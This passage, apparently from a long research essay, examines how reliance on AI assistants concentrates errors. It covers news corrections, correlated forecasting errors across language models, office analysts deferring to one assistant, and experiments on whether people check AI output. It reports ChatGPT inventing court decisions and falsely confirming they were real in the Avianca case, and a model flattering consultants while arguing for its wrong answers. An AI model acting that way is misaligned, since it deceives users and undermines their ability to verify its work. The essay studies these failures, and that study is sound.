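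That 61% cannot be compared with the audit's 45%, because a newspaper story contains many more facts than a chatbot's answer and some of the people cited were complaining about emphasis or tone. A fair comparison would give journalists and assistants the same questions and have graders mark the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Neither the EBU and BBC audit nor the NPR test did this. NPR's comparison with search engines comes closest, because search is what many people would otherwise use. Mike Caulfield, a researcher who teaches people to evaluate online information, told NPR that "you would be ecstatic" if three-quarters of students answered such questions correctly using a search engine.

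An assistant may therefore well make fewer factual errors than a hurried reporter. The objection is strong against the claim that switching to AI makes the average reader less well informed, but weaker on the question of how errors are discovered.

A newspaper shows the same text to all its readers, so when the *Times* misquoted Poilievre, thousands of people could have noticed the error, and one did. An assistant usually answers one person in a private conversation. That person asked because they did not know, so they are badly placed to spot a mistake. If they do spot it, nobody else who received the same wrong answer finds out. A newspaper can add a correction to an article for later readers, but an AI company that fixes an error has no simple way to tell the people it has already misinformed.

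Rival newspapers also have reason to expose each other's mistakes. The *Times* exposed several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about AI and truth, according to Axios. Asking a second AI assistant can expose mistakes too, but it helps less the more errors the two models share.

### Traffic and the supply of reporting

AI assistants get most of their information about recent events from original reporting, and they could reduce that supply if they keep readers away from the sites that publish it. When an assistant or a search summary answers a question, fewer people may visit the site that the information came from. The site would then sell fewer advertisements and subscriptions, and its owner would employ fewer reporters. Some events would go unreported, or only one outlet would report them, and the assistant would have no other report to compare with that one.

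Google search traffic to news sites fell by about a third in 2025, according to the analytics company Chartbeat, and news executives surveyed around the end of that year expected it to fall by a further 43% within three years. Small publishers seem to have lost the most. According to Chartbeat data from March 2026, cited by PPC Land, their search traffic had fallen by 60%. With a drop of that size, a site that got 40% of its visits from search would lose 24% of all its visits.

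AI's share of the fall is less certain. Readers are also moving to social media, which has overtaken news websites, according to The Nation's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*, and search engines often change how they rank pages. Search summaries are a more likely cause than chatbots because the summaries reach far more people. Simon notes that people who use AI for information report cutting back on search engines even more than on news, so Google may be losing visitors along with the publishers.

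The Living Library's *Media, democracy and generative AI* argues that AI companies take journalism on a massive scale and return little traffic or money, and that their automated visits strain publishers' servers, which small organisations find harder to bear. This explains well why publishers' income is in danger, but it does not establish how many reporters have lost their jobs as a result or which stories have gone uncovered. American newspapers were closing in large numbers long before chatbots existed, so a study would have to separate the effect of AI from the existing decline.

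There is better evidence that assistants depend on other people's checking. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack and colleagues tested AI models on false stories that had received little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had, so they failed to reject unchecked stories more than three times as often.

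Some of that gap may exist because fact-checkers choose stories that are easier to disprove. Full Fact's experience shows that publishing a correction does not guarantee every model will use it. Even so, if fact-checking organisations closed for lack of money, assistants would probably get worse at recognising false stories, and fewer people would be available to notice the decline.

Assistants may also draw unevenly on the outlets that remain. One study cited by Abu-Fadel found that chatbots concentrated their citations on a small group of British publishers, and another found that Microsoft's Copilot often bypassed regional outlets in Australia. A local paper that reports something different from the national press may then have little influence on the answer. *AI's got news for you*, a report on how four AI tools handle British news queries, calls for government policies that support the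 whole supply of information these tools depend on.

### Newsroom uses that add a check

AI can also give reporters evidence they would not otherwise have. In 2023 the *New York Times* used software to search satellite images of southern Gaza for craters the size left by 2,000-pound bombs. Journalists then reviewed the possible craters by eye and identified 208. No reporter could have searched so large an area by hand in the time available, and the images were independent of any army or government announcement. If the software mistook a water tank for a crater, a person could see the mistake in the picture.

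Caulfield, similarly, often starts with a chatbot when a subject is outside his expertise, partly because it can find fact-checks in languages he might not have searched. A fact-check's reliability depends on its own evidence, not on how he found it. Full Fact develops AI tools that scan news and social media for claims worth checking, and leaves the checking to people.

In each of these uses, the AI finds something that a person can check separately. The quotations at Ars Technica and the *Times* reached readers because nobody checked them. Given the blog post and a transcript of the speech, a simple program without any AI would have flagged both errors by searching for each quotation word for word.

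AI is less dependable when it has to judge whether a source deserves trust. A third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess a source's reliability, according to the Reuters Institute. *MEDIAREF* (2026) tests AI models on a more formal version of this task, writing background checks on news outlets from a collection of published evidence. The models did poorly on small outlets that had received little coverage. One wrote that there was "no public record" of The Jackson Sun, a local newspaper in Tennessee, failing a fact-check. Fact-checkers seldom examine small papers, but a reader could easily take that statement to mean the paper had a clean record.

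## Forecasting with several AI models

Someone who doubts an AI's answer can put the same question to another company's AI. This takes little effort and feels like getting a second opinion, but it is an independent check only if the two models tend to be wrong about different things. Forecasting is a good way to measure this because forecasters state a probability, the event later happens or doesn't, and researchers can then compare the size and direction of their errors.

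### Why averaging needs disagreement

Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, another gives 90%, and it rains. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. The two forecasts score 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.1² = 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast, 75%, scores 0.25² = 0.0625. If both forecasters had said 75%, averaging their forecasts would not have improved the score.

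Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out the identity behind this result, which holds for any group of forecasts:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

In the example, each forecast is 0.15 from the average, so the averaged forecast scores 0.085 − 0.15² = 0.0625. The subtracted term can't be negative, so the averaged forecast never scores worse than the members do on average, and it scores better only to the extent that they disagree. It can still score worse than the best member, as it does here.

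### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The answers became known between 2019 and 2025. Each model received a question's title and background and replied with a single probability. Spiro calculated the error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from that probability.

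The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. Gemini's errors had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74 with theirs, and the average across the three pairs was 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of an event, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar designs as possible reasons, but the study can't separate their effects.

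The models were newer than many of the questions, so they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78.

For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues. The comparison is loose because those forecasters answered different questions. Errors measured by subtracting the outcome also include bad luck. On coin tosses, for example, two forecasters who always said 50% would do as well as anyone could, yet their errors would be identical.

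On the same questions, the Metaculus crowd had an average squared error of 0.084, about half of the models' 0.16 to 0.18. To correct roughly for luck, suppose the crowd's error was unavoidable and the models shared it. If the rest of the models' errors had been unrelated, the overall correlation would have been about 0.5. It was 0.77, so the remaining errors must have had a correlation of a little over 0.5. The models therefore seem to have shared many avoidable mistakes, though the true gap between them and human forecasters is probably smaller than in the raw figures.

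### What three models are worth

Averaging k independent errors of equal size divides their variance by k. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, because each error overlaps with the k − 1 others. The group is therefore worth this many independent forecasters:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For Spiro's three models, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2.

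| Error correlation ρ | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.77, even a thousand models would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3 for the three models, which is slightly too high. With the correlation of a little over 0.5 from the rough correction, the three would be equivalent to about 1.4. The formula also leaves out the models' shared bias towards yes, which averaging can't remove.

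A high correlation also makes models less useful for catching each other's errors. If two sources each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and ρ = 0.77, the joint-error formula implies that the second would catch only about a fifth of the first one's errors.

### Whether the errors spread to people

If forecasters consult these models, the crowd might start to make the models' mistakes. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 and stayed open well into 2023. The study compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

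The crowd moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd's later forecasts and the models' answers were also both closer to the outcome, as they would be if people were simply learning from the news. After Spiro accounted for movement towards the outcome, little movement towards the models remained. For every 10 percentage points between the crowd and the models, the crowd moved an extra 0.23 points towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 points away from them to 0.73 points towards them.

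The test detected no influence, but it would probably have missed a small one. Spiro calculates that it had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The crowd forecast is also a median, which barely moves if only a minority of forecasters copy an AI. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, who are among the people least likely to defer to a weaker source.

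A bigger limitation is that the second forecast came only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and the study measured movement towards models that did not yet exist. Spiro concludes that the monoculture is "built but not yet activated". The correlations support the claim that it is built, but a test that ended in early 2023 provides almost no evidence of how forecasters have used AI since.

Spiro's third study tested whether people had come to overestimate on the same subjects as the models. Spiro sorted questions into five categories, such as technology and health, and compared the average human error in each with the models' average error. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data, and that forecasters may later have corrected for them.

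This evidence is weak because each correlation is calculated from only five data points. The later period had only six health questions and eight technology questions. If one technology question had turned out differently, the average human error in that category would have shifted by 0.125, enough to change its sign. The apparent reversal could easily be due to chance, according to a statistical test. The earlier resemblance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a few technology events that surprised everyone would have made people and models appear biased in the same direction.

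### Newer models

Spiro's models are now old, but newer ones still produce very similar forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven models forecast 104 football matches. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved the score by less than 1% compared with a typical model. This correlation can't be used in the effective-number formula, which requires the correlation between errors, not forecasts. The small gain from averaging is better evidence that the models had little to add to one another, because even independent forecasters should agree about a match between a strong team and a weak one if they are good.

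Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, asked which models are worth combining. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from 2025 and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model that they had trained to forecast. They combined five forecasts per question, with no more than three from any one model, which allowed 101 possible combinations. The best one used two forecasts from the model they had trained, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

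They then measured how much the score fell when they excluded a model and chose the best remaining combination. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points and excluding the trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Excluding Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Grok was only third in accuracy by itself, but its forecasts differed more from the other models' forecasts.

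The gains are small, and the researchers chose the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it, which inflates its score. They also give no margins of error. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A program trained to combine 15 models tended to give more weight to those with unusual errors (a correlation of 0.48), while its weights were almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

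A buyer who chooses a model by its accuracy score would miss the value of a model whose errors differ from those of other models. Three firms that each bought the top-ranked model would be acting sensibly, but they would all end up with the same errors.

Giving models different evidence may help as much as using different models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, describes research in which AI agents given different evidence followed each other less and made larger revisions to their forecasts than agents given the same evidence. Discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models, but not in groups of copies of one model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents may reinforce each other's errors in such discussions, creating a false consensus.

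### The same wrong answer

Two wrong models still disagree if their wrong answers differ. If two models chose at random among three wrong options, they would pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found much more agreement than that, especially between models that share a developer or underlying design. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

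More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, possibly because strong models rarely choose an obviously bad option, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with one very plausible wrong answer. Whatever the cause, replacing two models with better ones may reduce the number of errors but make each remaining error harder to find by comparing the models' answers.

On 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote did worse than the best model alone. A user without the answer key could not tell which model was right on a given question, and some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

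If every model in a panel gets the same 5% of questions wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that how often all the models miss the same question depends on the question format. On a set of hard science questions, there were almost none that every model got wrong when choosing from a list, but there were some when the models had to write their own answers. Across the open-ended tests, such shared failures were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as the correlations between pairs of models implied, so measuring only pairs underestimates how often a whole panel fails together.

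### AI systems and professional forecasters

People still make different errors from AI models, and until recently they were also much better forecasters. Metaculus runs a tournament that compares forecasting bots with ten professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of leading bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. By summer 2026, the gap was 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This was a statistical tie, since equally good teams would show a gap at least that large by chance more than 90% of the time.

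Small teams of the best bots did better than large teams. In summer 2026, the ten best bots together scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Metaculus had found a similar pattern in the spring, when the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and larger teams did worse. Combining a few bots' forecasts helped a little, but adding weaker bots made the median less accurate.

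A tie in accuracy doesn't show whether two teams make the same mistakes. The spring results suggest that the professionals and the bots made at least some different ones. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the averages were close. Metaculus had also hidden the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. The professionals could still have used AI in their own research, which would make the two teams more alike.

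A bot can also score well by repeating somebody else's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters' scores on these questions with the market price's score. Of the forecasters with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price and none did convincingly better. The superforecasters were one of the two entries that came close.

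Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting. Good Judgment works with superforecasters and has an interest in their reputation, but its reasoning is sound for any bot that relies heavily on the price. Such a bot may be very accurate, but it would give a trader little independent check on the market because its forecasts would mostly repeat the market price.

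### A defence of relying on one system

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan think critics exaggerate the dangers of a monoculture. They mainly discuss hiring. A common objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a candidate it ranks low will never find work. They reply that the number of jobs stays the same. Once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, so a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are.

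Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described two firms that are each hiring one person and can use either their own algorithm or a slightly better public one. Each firm makes a better hire by switching to the public algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both switch, the average quality of the two hires can fall, because both firms now rely on the same assessment of the candidates instead of two separate ones.

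Hedden and Raghavan answer that a single system can combine several estimates. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates whose true ability the firms could only estimate. Separate algorithms with independent errors led to better hires than one shared algorithm of the same quality. But a shared system that averaged all the separate estimates did best, because every firm could use all the information. A combined system can always do at least as well as separate ones, since it could copy their decisions.

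Separate systems had a further advantage when people learned from experience. Suppose there are two restaurants, and everyone goes to whichever has the better record so far. If the better restaurant has a bad first week, people may stop going and never learn that it is better. Several groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. If each of three groups has a 10% chance of settling on the worse restaurant, all three do so only 0.1% of the time. As long as one group keeps visiting the better restaurant, anyone who compares the records can find out which is better. The researchers prove a general version of this result. They add that real platforms deliberately try some uncertain options, and that a few customers who ignore the recommendations can keep enough information coming in.

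They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm that finds good candidates the shared algorithm overlooked will profit from them. That is plausible for employers, who see how their new staff perform, but less reassuring for someone who asks an AI a factual question and never learns that the answer was wrong.

### Combined systems with shared training data

The separate estimates in the hiring simulation had independent errors, unlike those of AI models trained on much of the same text. Each estimate of a candidate in the simulation had a typical error of 0.5, on a scale where candidates' abilities typically varied by 1. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the error to about 0.16. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.77, as in Spiro's forecasts, the effective-number formula shows that averaging ten cuts it only to about 0.45. The correlation for hiring algorithms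 may well be lower, but anyone who wants the full benefit of combining them needs to measure it.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that correlated errors weaken the case for separate systems. Their main comparison still holds, because shared training data reduces the value of keeping the models separate about as much as it reduces the value of combining them. If three models are nearly copies of each other, an organisation loses little by dropping two of them, and combining all three doesn't give it an independent check.

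The defence also concerns the quality of decisions more than finding errors. A combined system that reports only its average hides disagreements that might have prompted someone to investigate. But a single algorithm makes some faults, such as discrimination against a group, easier to trace because every outcome comes from one ranking. Breast screening programmes that use the same model can also pool their results and find its faults sooner.

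Hedden and Raghavan also acknowledge a practical obstacle. To combine the judgments of many hiring managers, somebody would have to keep asking them, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. A combined system is only as varied as the sources that still feed it, and maintaining those sources costs money.

### One adviser for a hundred scientists

Advice can also make people more alike when they check it carefully. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 scientists searching for the best solution to a problem with 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on some of the others, much as the right statistical test depends on how a researcher collected the data. In each round, a scientist could copy a successful colleague, try changing one choice, or ask an AI.

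The AI could advise on ten of the 20 choices, and it advised everyone to copy what the most successful scientist was doing on those ten. This reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average compared with communities that had no AI. Moderate use of the AI still led the community to better solutions when the AI's ten choices were largely independent of the other ten. When the two halves depended heavily on each other, the advice was of little use, and frequent use made the final solutions worse.

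The AI could hurt communities of broadly skilled scientists the most. It helped them make quick progress at first, but they often ended up with worse solutions than similar communities without it, because everyone had settled too early on a decent approach. An evaluation of only the first few rounds would have shown the early benefit and missed the later harm.

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, the AI copied a randomly chosen scientist from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader, which helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. In the second, the AI suggested the single change to each scientist's own choices that would help that person most. This worked on a wider range of problems and, with light use, preserved the variety of approaches. But it assumed that the AI had complete information about each scientist's work and could perfectly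 predict the result of any change.

The simulation doesn't show how large these effects are in real laboratories, and it probably understates the harm from bad advice. The simulated scientists could tell at once whether a suggestion would improve their work and rejected any that would not, so bad advice only wasted a turn. Variety still fell, even though every scientist checked every suggestion against the truth.

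## Office workers who ask the assistant first

Staff can come to depend on one AI assistant without any manager deciding that they should. Each person asks it first because it saves time and is usually right. The group's decisions can get worse even if each of those choices is sensible.

### Five analysts and one assistant

Suppose five analysts each answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a supplier will survive the year, and their firm goes with the majority. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

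10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%

The firm then buys an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Adopting its answers makes an analyst ten percentage points more accurate, so each analyst has good reason to do it, but everyone who copies the assistant casts the same vote.

| Analysts who copy the assistant | Average accuracy of the five | Accuracy of the majority |
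|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 82% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 84% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 86% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% |

The first analyst to switch to the assistant helps the group, because that analyst becomes more accurate and still makes errors independently of the others. When the third analyst switches, the assistant has a majority of the votes, and the remaining analysts can no longer change the result. A firm that assessed each analyst separately would see their average accuracy rise with each switch.

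If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the group's accuracy rises from 94.2% to 95% even when all five workers copy it. If only two copy it, accuracy rises to 96.8%.

The firm also loses information about where its errors are. Over 10,000 questions, the majority of the five independent analysts is wrong 579 times, but all five agree on the wrong answer only about three times. In 512 of the 579 cases, the vote is three to two. A manager who reviewed every three-to-two vote would recheck 2,560 questions and cover most of the errors. Five analysts who copy the 95% accurate assistant make only 500 errors, but they are unanimous every time, so the manager can't use the votes to decide which answers to check.

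Few firms ask five people the same question, and real analysts read the same newspapers and took similar courses, so 94.2% is optimistic. The 90% may be optimistic too, because people don't always do as well as the assistant they are using. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public used AI models to work out what was wrong with a patient. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

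### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do with their own opinion once they find a more reliable source. The debate began with human experts, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends it to AI systems.

Linda Zagzebski and others hold that the expert's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. They argue that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own view will tend to make you less accurate. This is correct for an analyst who is equally good at every question. If the analyst is right 80% of the time and the assistant 90%, they would disagree on 26% of yes-or-no questions, and the assistant would be right in 69% of those disagreements.

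Jennifer Lackey and others think an expert's verdict is strong evidence to weigh alongside everything else a person knows. Their approach works better when someone knows some subjects much better than others. Suppose the analyst is right 95% of the time on the half of the questions that concern long-standing clients and 65% of the time on the rest, which is still 80% overall. An analyst who follows the assistant only on the unfamiliar half will be right 92.5% of the time, compared with 90% for always following it, and will catch nearly half of the assistant's errors instead of none. These gains depend on analysts knowing which questions they are good at. An overconfident analyst would overrule the assistant when it was right.

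Lange sides with Lackey and thinks the dangers of replacement are greater with AI. Users may assume that the system has already considered whatever they know, and it shows none of the hesitation that might put them on guard. Lange proposes that people defer to a proven system by default, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
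- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something that the system probably did not take into account.

This is sensible advice for an individual, but it protects independence less than it seems to. When none of the four exceptions applies, the user defers to the assistant, as Zagzebski would recommend. Two of the exceptions also require other ways of finding the truth. Someone has to find the repeated errors, and if everyone in the firm uses the same assistant, there may be no comparable source left with a different answer.

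Both camps also ask what one person should believe, but colleagues need to know what that person would have concluded alone. An analyst can be right to accept the assistant's "yes" and still report that their own reading of the accounts pointed to "no". If analysts report only their final beliefs, the firm loses their own readings of the accounts, even when each analyst was right to defer to the assistant.

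### What workers say about checking

Most of the evidence about offices is self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who use AI, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Respondents said they spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. Those who had not thought critically gave reasons such as lacking time or believing it was not part of their job.

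These are correlations between a person's own ratings, so they can't show that confidence causes people to check less. People may be most confident in the AI on tasks where it is reliable. Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who forwards an AI's text unedited may have read it carefully and found nothing to change.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 members of the American public in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 13% said they always did, but only 25% mentioned comparing it with another source. Respondents answered in their own words, so some of the rest may have made this comparison without mentioning it. Others described reading the answer for tone or relevance, which can improve a text without revealing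 false statements in it.

Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, which misses errors that look normal. One respondent checked at first but stopped after coming to trust the assistant more. That may have been reasonable given the evidence so far, but this person is now unlikely to notice if the assistant gets worse.

Surveys of employees give lower figures. Allwork.Space's *One in Three Workers Skip Reviewing AI Output, Putting Accuracy at Risk* (2026) reports a survey by Resume Now, a company that sells tools for writing CVs, in which 35% of American workers rarely or only occasionally checked AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and more than half said that relying on it too much had led to mistakes at work.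 These figures could still be consistent with the 75%, because someone who checks contracts but not emails could truthfully report checking in one survey and not checking in another.

Some people routinely check the answers they get. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of regular users, quotes one who takes every answer "somewhere else to verify it". Another compares several AI models side by side, which helps less than it seems to if the models make the same errors. A third had stopped using AI to find research papers because sorting the real ones from the invented took as long as searching by hand. Axios also notes that checking can use up the time the tool saved.

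### Passing the check to a colleague

A worker who doesn't check the assistant's answer may be leaving that to whoever receives the work. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 of about 990 respondents complained that colleagues sent them AI output they had to verify, shorten or redo. Some senders attached a note asking the reader to check for accuracy, and one recipient wrote, "It's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

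The recipient is often less able to check a document than the sender, who knows what they asked the assistant and which documents they gave it. The recipient sees only the finished text. Among the respondents, 149 said they looked for signs that a person had paid attention, and about half of these relied on stock phrases and formatting. Those clues show how someone produced a document but not whether it is true, so readers relying on them would miss a false figure in well-edited prose.

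The note warning that AI can make mistakes probably does little. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on such warnings and found their effects weak and mixed. In one experiment, medical students who saw a warning accepted the AI's diagnostic advice about as readily as students who did not.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can directly observe whether people check AI output by giving them output that contains a known mistake. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, March 2026) reports six experiments of this kind with 1,370 participants, most of whom imagined themselves in a service job. In one experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts that an AI had supposedly written for a clothing shop. One post wrongly said the shop was open around the clock, and another wrongly promised free shipping on every order. The correct details were in the instructions.

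Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that basic verification was enough and that no manager would review the posts. People who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on a complacency scale. Each extra point on that scale raised the odds of approving a wrong post by 60% to 75% but had no clear effect on the odds of approving a correct one.

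The researchers repeated the test with 160 retail workers. This time an AI summary of customer reviews praised the range of colours, which no customer had mentioned. Complacency again made people more likely to approve the mistake, and years of retail experience gave no detectable protection. People who felt readier to use AI were also more likely to approve the mistake, with each extra point of readiness roughly doubling the odds.

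Le and Kunz call weak accountability the primary driver of complacency, a stronger claim than these results support. In the first two experiments, accountability explained no more than 7% of the differences between people. Their main analysis also used how accountable people said they felt instead of which instructions they had received. As with the airline pilots who felt accountable, the feeling may not have caused the checking.

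The later experiments show where the problem is likely to be worst. Weak accountability had its largest effect when the procedure was complicated and several other urgent tasks were waiting, as happens in many offices. Complacent people were less willing to check when they worked in a team, but not when they worked alone. Similarly, people in the simulated chemical plant monitored less when they had a partner.

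In the last experiment, which concerned a warranty claim, the AI's letter blamed the customer's electricity supply for a fault in a television, although the diagnostic report suggested a defect inside the set. Among people whose employer would judge them on following the procedure, those who were more complacent were more likely to accept the AI's error. This link did not appear among people whose employer would judge them on the result. Staff who are asked to tick a box marked "verified" may therefore tick it without checking the AI's work.

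In all six experiments, the right answer was on the participants' screens. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead had 1,372 participants work out the answers to reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants had an AI assistant that sometimes gave faulty answers. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

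In one of the experiments, half of the participants earned a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The same participants got both the money and the feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped. This matters to employers, who can easily pay a bonus but can seldom tell staff within seconds whether a market forecast or a legal opinion was correct.

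The 75% who say they check and the 20% of faulty answers that people overruled don't show that people exaggerate how much they check, because the figures come from different people doing different things, and getting an online puzzle wrong has no consequences. Researchers could test this better by asking office workers how often they check and then examining records of which sources they opened. Blanchard and colleagues found that most experiments recorded only whether people ended up relying on the AI, not whether they had doubted it or tried to verify it.

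### Arguing with the assistant

Many people check an assistant's answer by questioning the same assistant. Researchers who watched consultants at Boston Consulting Group do this found that the model often generated arguments for its wrong answers. Axios reports that its replies used more techniques of persuasion, including flattery, as the consultants pushed harder. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that some people are "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. The study used an older model, and newer ones may change their answers more easily when challenged. That would not make them better checks, since a model that changes its answer after every objection will also abandon correct answers.

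A lawsuit in New York shows what can happen when a professional relies on this kind of check. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a reply that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. ChatGPT had made them up. Four sets of people were in a position to find out:

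| Who | What they could have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Schwartz, who wrote the reply | Read each decision in a legal database | Asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were |
| Peter LoDuca, who signed it | Looked up the cases, or asked Schwartz where they came from | Trusted a colleague of more than 25 years |
| Avianca's lawyers | Searched for the cases | Searched, failed to find them and told the court |
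| Judge Kevin Castel | Searched, and demanded copies | Did both, then fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 |

LoDuca signed the document because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. Neither lawyer had read the decisions, although to an outsider both appeared to vouch for the citations. When the judge demanded copies, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also produced. Schwartz later testified that he had thought the cases might be hard to get hold of, and had never imagined that ChatGPT could invent one. Like the traffic operator who took the *Rosco Poplar*'s grounding alert for a software error, he explained away the disagreement instead of doubting the source.

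ChatGPT was new to the profession then, and today's assistants can link to the decisions they cite, so a lawyer can check them faster. But courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for invented citations since that case, and Blanchard and colleagues note that judges treat such citations as failures to verify rather than excusable faults in a tool.

Avianca's lawyers caught the error because they had access to the same law reports and a client who would gain from finding a mistake. An internal memo has no opposing side to check it. If Schwartz had used the six cases to advise Mata privately on whether to sue, probably no one would have looked them up.

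### Finding more sources

Assistants can also lead people to evidence they would otherwise have missed. Marchal and colleagues expect AI agents to broaden access to specialised knowledge, and some of Kelley's respondents said they open an assistant's links when the task is important. In experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

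Workers could also use the time an assistant saves to read more. Le and Kunz cite an experiment in which consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks, 25.1% faster and at higher quality. Workers and their managers decide whether to use the spare time to check more sources or do more tasks, and neither Lee's survey nor Kelley's measured how many sources people used with and without an assistant.

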